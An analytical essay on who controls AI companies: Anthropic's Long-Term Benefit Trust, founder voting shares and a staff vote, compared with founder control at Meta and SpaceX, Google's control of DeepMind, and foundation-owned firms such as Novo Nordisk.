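The founders and the trust can also block each other. Delaware law normally gives the holders of a class of shares a veto over changes that damage that class's rights, so the founders can't vote on their own to abolish the trust's seats. The trust's directors can't rewrite the company's charter without a shareholder vote, which Founder LLC would decide.

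### The staff vote

To resolve this stand-off, a committee of Anthropic's board can send certain decisions of the trust to a vote of employees. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

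How much this protects a chief executive depends on which decisions staff can vote on. If staff can reverse the election or removal of a director, the trustees would need support from the staff, or at least the committee, to remove a popular leader. If staff can vote only on, for example, changes to the trust's own rules, the trust's directors could still dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone.

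A secret ballot would show what staff want more reliably than the letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI, because nobody would have to take sides in front of colleagues. Employees may also know more than the trustees about how the company handles safety.

But staff would still worry about their own shares, as at OpenAI. They also work for the chief executive, whose job is at stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said in 2023 that a company's leaders "hire and manage the employees". A staff vote therefore lets people who depend on the chief executive judge those who are supposed to oversee him.

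Rijo found that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. This stops rivals from gaining votes at Anthropic by hiring its staff, but it also means that someone who resigns in protest and joins OpenAI gives up any say in the outcome.

A staff vote that can only overrule the trust mostly protects the chief executive. It would be a much stronger check if employees could also use it against management, for example to make the board reconsider releasing a model.

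### Four trustees and a vacancy

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, chairs the trust. Other members include Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in July 2026. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

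The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field."

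The current trustees are distinguished people who could plausibly stand up to a chief executive. But none of them is an AI safety researcher, even though Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it intends trustees to have. Paul Christiano, one of the best AI safety researchers, was among the first five trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government. He is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

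The directors the trust has elected don't fill this gap. Anthropic now has a board committee on safety and risk, which it lacked when Stelling and colleagues assessed its framework in 2025. In late October the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's Reuters story *Who controls powerful AI?* Running a drug company is useful experience, because its managers must test dangerous products and persuade a regulator they are safe. But neither man could easily tell whether Anthropic's researchers had tried hard enough to bring out a model's hidden abilities.

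Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many, and the sitting trustees choose new ones. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who isn't contributing, but could also make it easy to drop one who causes trouble. For example, the only trustee who wants a new chief executive might be gone within a year if the others can decline to renew the term.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no shares in Anthropic so that they won't profit from its decisions, but a senior job at the company can be worth a great deal. A trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with management. There is no public evidence that Cuéllar went easy on management, and he may have been the best person for the job. Still, Anthropic could remove the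 temptation by making former trustees wait two or three years before they work for it.

### Daniela Amodei's other jobs

Anthropic's president chairs the board that oversees its chief executive, who is her brother. She also sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Most companies listed on Nasdaq must fill that committee with independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because it is a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The trust holds most of those votes at Anthropic. It was set up partly to keep management in check, but its voting power also exempts the company from one of the normal checks on management.

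Her seat gives her less power than it would at an ordinary company, where the committee picks nearly all board candidates. Anthropic's trustees and founders can decide for themselves whom to elect. But the trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. As the prospectus describes it, the committee can't veto the choice, but its members could try to talk the trustees out of it. It would be easy to give that notice only to independent directors.

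Hastings is the lead independent director, whom boards usually appoint when their chair isn't independent. A lead independent director typically runs the meetings that executives don't attend, so Hastings would probably have to organise any board discussion about dismissing Dario Amodei.

### After the founders leave

Founder LLC loses its special share if the number of co-founders in it stays below three for 90 days. At least five of the seven would have to leave for that to happen. None of the co-founders is close to retirement age, so their control could last for decades. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute that control, and they keep it even if they give away most of their own stock, as they have pledged to do.

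Once the share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors whom Founder LLC now has the votes to choose. But the board will also be divided into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, since a buyer could replace only some of the directors each year. Many large American companies have since given them up under pressure from investors. If each group at Anthropic included one of the three seats, shareholders would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and the trust would still elect the other four.

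Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He is probably right in that nobody else will be able to outvote the trust's directors. But the staggered terms could also weaken the trust. Shareholders can usually remove directors with such terms early only for cause. If the trust's directors refused to dismiss a failing chief executive, the trustees might therefore have to wait up to three years to replace them, unless Anthropic's charter makes an exception for the trust.

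The board would choose a new chief executive by the same vote it would use to dismiss one. If the trust's four directors agreed, they could appoint a safety researcher, a co-founder or someone from another company. The founders couldn't stop them by voting their shares, but a new leader would struggle to run Anthropic if the people who built it wanted to leave.

### Changing the trust

The trust has no end date, but its terms can change. Under the 2023 design, most changes needed the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the terms without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong, but it didn't publish the size of the majority required.

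*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argued that this made it impossible to know whether the trust had any real power. Such a body exists to act against the wishes of people with a lot of money at stake. If those people could abolish it whenever it became inconvenient, its right to elect directors would mean little.

When loops read the charter in October 2026, it had no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust. Even converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any power to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, and urged Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic did so less than three weeks later, and according to Rijo, that agreement and the founders' agreement are now public as exhibits to its stock market filing. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich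 mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz originally from the Wall Street Journal, had called the trust opaque four days before Anthropic published the agreement. That criticism no longer applies to the rules, but outsiders still can't see how the trustees use them.

If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the people who can overrule the trust are now mainly insiders. This protects the trust from Amazon, Google and the stock market, but not from the founders and employees it is supposed to oversee.

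The filing also covers what would happen if someone with no duty to follow Anthropic's mission came to hold the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose, Reuters reported. This protection is limited, because those rules give directors wide discretion and the new holder could choose most of the directors.

### Protection from investors and buyers

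Supporters of the design can say that Anthropic needs someone who is able to turn down money for the sake of safety, and that investors who have paid for shares usually don't want to. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from this kind of pressure from investors. An ordinary company that delayed a training run, as Anthropic did in November, might face a campaign to replace its directors. At Anthropic such a campaign would fail unless the founders or the trust supported it.

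The pressure may well come. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), people expect Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars.

A hostile buyer, like an impatient investor, could not gain control of the board by buying shares on the stock market, however much it spent. Anthropic has long worried about authoritarian governments or criminals gaining control of powerful AI, so this protection has a purpose beyond keeping the founders in charge.

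Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale to business partners. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Shares in those with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class of share trailed by 2.4 points. But this doesn't show that unequal votes make companies better, because investors are most willing to accept them from founders they already admire. Like Fahlenbrach's results on founders, the figures also measure returns to shareholders, not safety.

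Investors without votes can still have influence, as Microsoft's part in Altman's return showed. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Google can link some of its promised funding to Anthropic's revenue, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, although there is no evidence that suppliers have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. A board that wanted to dismiss Amodei would still have to consider how Google and Broadcom would react.

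### Who oversees the overseers?

The strongest objection is that Anthropic's leaders chose much of their own supervision. The company designed the trust, and the trustees have picked their successors ever since. Four trustees and seven founders now elect every director of a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion. In its annual *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) promised to give the public "an honest accounting" of its work, but the public has no vote on trustees or directors, and public shareholders have very little voting power.

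A supporter could fairly reply that letting well-qualified trustees with no shares choose their own successors may be the least bad option. Shareholders would probably choose people who cared more about profit, and a government could use the power to punish a company it disliked. But if no outsider can replace the trustees, it becomes more important to know whether they ever disagree with the company.

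The trust doesn't appear ever to have opposed management in public, even over the founders' new voting share, which strengthened the people it oversees. Its trustees may well have argued against some decisions in private, since they advise Anthropic's leaders on major questions about AI's risks, and Anthropic has to warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz says the trust can stop company decisions, but it would have to do so through its directors, and there is no public example of that.

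Outsiders can't distinguish a trust that quietly gets its way from one that never asks for anything. OpenAI's safety committee has some public record, because Kolter testified that it had twice asked for a model to be delayed. Nobody has said anything similar about Anthropic's trustees. The *Public Benefit Report* ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust, and the trustees could use next year's to list the decisions they questioned, how management responded, and why they left a board seat empty for months before the company went public.

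## How founder, parent-company and foundation control compare

Anthropic's trust dates from 2023, and the OpenAI Foundation got its present powers in 2025, so neither has much of a record. Other ways of controlling a company are older. A founder holds most of the votes at Meta and SpaceX, a parent company appoints the leader of Google DeepMind, and charitable foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for more than a century.

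### Fifteen shares against eighty-five

A founder can sell most of a company and still decide who runs it by keeping shares that carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder owns 15 with ten votes each. The other 85 shares have one vote each, so the founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%. With ten votes a share, a founder needs to own only a little over 9% of the company to outvote everyone else.

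Meta is close to this example. Meta (2026) reported that holders of 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in its annual meeting on May 27, 2026, directly or by proxy. Class B shares made up 16% of the shares at the meeting but had 66% of the votes, because they have ten votes each and Class A shares have one. If every Class A holder had supported a proposal and every Class B holder had opposed it, the proposal would have lost by almost two to one.

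Sources differ on how many of Meta's Class B shares Zuckerberg owns. A shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts his share of Meta's votes at more than 61%, which would mean he owns nearly all the Class B shares. Open MIC puts his share of Class B at 90%, which would give him about 55% of the votes. The proposal asked Meta to phase out the extra votes over seven years or another period the board could justify. Because Zuckerberg has a majority by either estimate, it couldn't pass unless he voted to give up his own control. Outside investors' proposals at the 2026 meeting also failed, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026).

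Meta's directors have the ordinary legal power to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then vote them out and elect directors who would reappoint him. A brave board could use the time in between to tell the public why it had acted.

### Only Musk can dismiss Musk

SpaceX's directors can't remove Elon Musk on their own. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), filed shortly before the company's stock market listing in June, describes a charter under which he can lose his board seat and his posts as chief executive and chair only if the holders of a majority of the Class B votes agree. He owns more than 90% of the Class B shares. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* called this "effectively a self-vote".

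Musk owned 48.4% of SpaceX at the end of June and has held more than 82% of its votes since the listing, Reuters reported. SpaceX's own figure of 84.4% also counts shares he has options to buy. His control of SpaceX gives him control of xAI, which SpaceX bought. He controlled both companies at the time, so he was on both sides of the deal.

Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. They keep this right for as long as any Class B share exists. Before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this right because it gives Class B holders control of the board independently of their extra votes (CII, 2026).

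A Class B share normally becomes an ordinary share when its owner sells it. If Musk sold four-fifths of his shares, he would own about 9% of the company and lose his majority of the general vote. But he would still have most of the remaining Class B shares, so he could choose most of the directors. He can also pass Class B shares to his family with their extra votes. His heirs could then choose who runs one of the largest AI developers, although research on family companies gives little reason to expect founders' descendants to be as good at this as the founders.

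Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued that Musk was removing shareholders' three most powerful ways to pressure a chief executive, starting with the vote, according to *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026). SpaceX's filing also makes lawsuits very difficult. Shareholders who want to sue the directors on the company's behalf must together own 3% of it, a stake worth more than $55 billion in August. By comparison, shares worth $2 million are enough at a listed public benefit corporation to sue over how directors balance profit and mission.

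Shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote must first solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk combined hold less than 20%, so anyone making a proposal would have to solicit him.

Someone outside Meta might still be able to remove Zuckerberg. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sued Musk over his tweets about taking Tesla private and asked a court to bar him from running any public company. He settled, gave up the chair of Tesla for at least three years and stayed on as chief executive. The SEC could try the same with Zuckerberg, but it would need evidence that he had broken securities law, and a chief executive can take terrible risks with AI without misleading investors.

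Founder control also makes it easy to drop a public purpose. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission.

### Murati's extra vote

Mira Murati's control of Thinking Machines is unusual because it also extends to board votes. In 2025 The Information reported that documents the company had shared with potential investors in a $2 billion funding round gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors would have four in total. Adding directors wouldn't remove her majority, because her vote would grow with the board. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, described this as essentially a full veto over decisions such as selling the company or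 firing executives.

The founding team would also get shares with 100 times the normal votes, according to Fortune's *The new extreme in founder-friendly deals* (2025). People who own about 1% of a company through such shares can outvote everyone else. Nnamdi Okike, a venture capitalist, told Fortune that if one founder can win every board vote, the other directors effectively have no role in the most important decisions. He expected few investors to accept these terms.

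Murati probably still has this power, though Thinking Machines declined to comment on the terms and hasn't confirmed them publicly. New investors may have a chance to change them, since the company was in talks in September 2026 to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*).

Even a founder with this much control can't stop people from leaving, so the staff of a small laboratory may be a stronger check on its founder than the board is. In January 2026 Murati parted ways with her chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI along with another co-founder, Luke Metz.

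### How Google changed DeepMind's leader

A parent company can replace the head of a laboratory it owns without a shareholder vote. Pichai put Hassabis in charge of Google DeepMind in April 2023, when he merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. In June 2025 he made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu also remained DeepMind's chief technology officer and moved from London to California, according to Reuters. For more than a year, he reported directly to Pichai in the first role and to Hassabis in the second.

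Pichai and Hassabis told staff about the latest change on August 5, 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, they presented it as something they both wanted. Pichai wrote that they had been discussing a new role for a long time. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on the big picture, including how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the world.

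Others thought the laboratory's problems had more to do with Hassabis stepping back. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described a laboratory in trouble. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that some outsiders saw the announcement as an indictment of Google's position in AI. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, found two competing explanations for why he had stepped back. Both could be partly true, since someone who would rather work on the big picture may be happy to step back when the models are late.

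In his message, Pichai praised Kavukcuoglu's research breakthroughs and wrote that Google had to "continue to move fast", which suggests he was looking for research ability and speed. Neither his message nor Hassabis's contains the word "safety", although Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right for humanity. A note to staff won't list every reason for an appointment, but Google has given no sign that anyone responsible for safety had a say in this one.

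Alphabet's board can replace Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. So two founders have the final say over Google DeepMind too, although neither runs it.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's founders anticipated this problem when they sold the company to Google in 2014. They got Google to promise an ethics board, but Google never said who was on it. They then spent years negotiating for more independence. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had asked for a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff that spring that the talks were over. A Google committee made up mostly of Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

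DeepMind's founders had very little to bargain with. Google already owned the whole company, so they could only ask Google to give up some control. DeepMind also depended on Google for money and computers. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have needed another backer willing to cover losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

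DeepMind's founders would have had a better chance of limiting Google's control in 2014, when Google was still trying to buy their company. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they still controlled the company, and investors who bought shares later had to accept it.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Of all bodies with a public purpose, foundations have the longest record of controlling companies. The Carlsberg Foundation, which supports science, dates from 1876, and the foundation that owns the German lens maker Zeiss dates from 1889. Foundations also control the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy. Typically, a founder gave the foundation enough shares to control the company permanently, and the foundation's charter requires its directors to look after the company and spend the foundation's share of the profits on good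 causes.

Chief executives of foundation-owned companies tend to stay for a long time. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. For example, three men ran Novo Nordisk and its main predecessor from 1981 to 2025, for an average of almost 15 years each.

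Long service by managers can mean that a foundation is patient, which may suit a company whose research takes decades, or that nobody is paying attention to how well they do their jobs. Earlier research by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that Danish companies owned by foundations performed about as well as others, so if foundations are too slow to dismiss bad managers, this doesn't seem to hurt performance much. But the companies that founders give to foundations are usually already successful and stable, so they have less reason to change their leaders, whoever owns them.

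The most useful finding for OpenAI comes from *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), in which Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies with each other. Companies did better financially when they were, roughly speaking, more separate from the foundations that owned them. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a foundation's directors judge a company more objectively when they see it much as an outside investor would. The study didn't measure public benefit, but it is still a reason to worry about the OpenAI Foundation, where nine of the 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

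### Novo Nordisk in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. It used that voting power twice in 2025.

On May 16 Novo Nordisk announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, its chief executive since 2017, would leave. The company attributed the change to its recent difficulties in the market and its falling share price, which had more than halved since mid-2024 as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground. It said Jørgensen and the board had made the decision together, after talks between the company's board and the foundation's. But Jørgensen told Danish television that he hadn't expected it. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been chief executive before Jørgensen, joined the company's board as an observer.

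The board chose Maziar Mike Doustdar, who ran the company's international operations. He took over on August 7, twelve weeks after the first announcement.

The directors who had replaced the chief executive then lost their own seats. On October 21 the company's chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave because they couldn't agree with the foundation about the future board. They wanted to add some new members while keeping some continuity, but the foundation's board wanted a much bigger change. At a special meeting on November 14, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and the foundation's other candidates as directors. Some large investors were unhappy that one person would lead both boards, but they didn't have the votes to stop it.

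The foundation's motives seem to have been commercial. Sørensen said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. Neither dispute appears to have been about the safety of the company's drugs or whether patients could afford them. Commercial motives are compatible with the foundation's purpose, which includes giving the company a stable basis for its business. The case is therefore much better evidence that a foundation can remove a chief executive than that it would do so to protect the public.

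Something similar happened at Tata, India's largest business group. Charitable trusts own about two-thirds of its parent company, Tata Sons, and in 2016 their chair was Ratan Tata, who had led the group until 2012. That October the board dismissed his successor, Cyrus Mistry, and brought Ratan Tata back as interim chair. Both foundations acted quickly, and each was led by someone who knew the business well but had a personal interest in whether a successor was doing the job properly. A foundation led by a former chief executive may be better at noticing that the company is losing its market than at questioning its long-standing practices.

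### Who chooses, and who can correct them

| | Founder control | Parent company | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the leader | The founder, usually by keeping the job | The parent's chief executive | Directors whom the foundation elects |
| What they select for | The founder's own aims | Value to the parent's business | The foundation's purpose, which often includes the company's success |
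| How fast they can dismiss the leader | Never, if the founder is the leader and refuses to go | Within a day | Days if the directors agree; weeks if the foundation must replace them first |
| Who can correct the selector | Regulators and courts, if the founder breaks the law | The parent's board and whoever elects it | Officials who supervise charities, and courts |

The best reason to let a founder keep control is that an AI company may one day need to do something nearly all its investors oppose, such as shelving its most valuable model. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022 while Zuckerberg was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality, and a chief executive without his voting control might well have lost the job. That control would also let him stop training new models for a year. However, most of the virtual reality spending hasn't paid off, and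 nobody could force him to stop training. Anthropic's Founder LLC reduces the danger of unchecked control by dividing it among seven people, as long as they are willing to disagree with each other.

A parent company can prepare a successor before it needs one. Kavukcuoglu had been reporting to Pichai for more than a year when he took over, whereas OpenAI's directors had to approach at least five people in three days. But Hassabis went along with his change of role, so we can't tell from his case what would happen if Google tried to remove a popular head of DeepMind who wanted to stay. A parent that makes most of its money from something else may also find it easier to delay a model than a company that depends on its next release. But if the parent's chief executive mainly wants to catch up with competitors, they can remove a cautious leader as quickly as a reckless one.

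A foundation has a legal duty to serve a purpose beyond its own wealth, and a public official can enforce that duty. In 2002 the trust that controlled Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell the company to diversify its investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to block the sale, the trust gave up, and many of its trustees had left by the end of the year. No official could have stopped a founder from selling his own shares. But the attorney general may have had political reasons to intervene, because the sale was very unpopular in the town of Hershey and he was running for governor.
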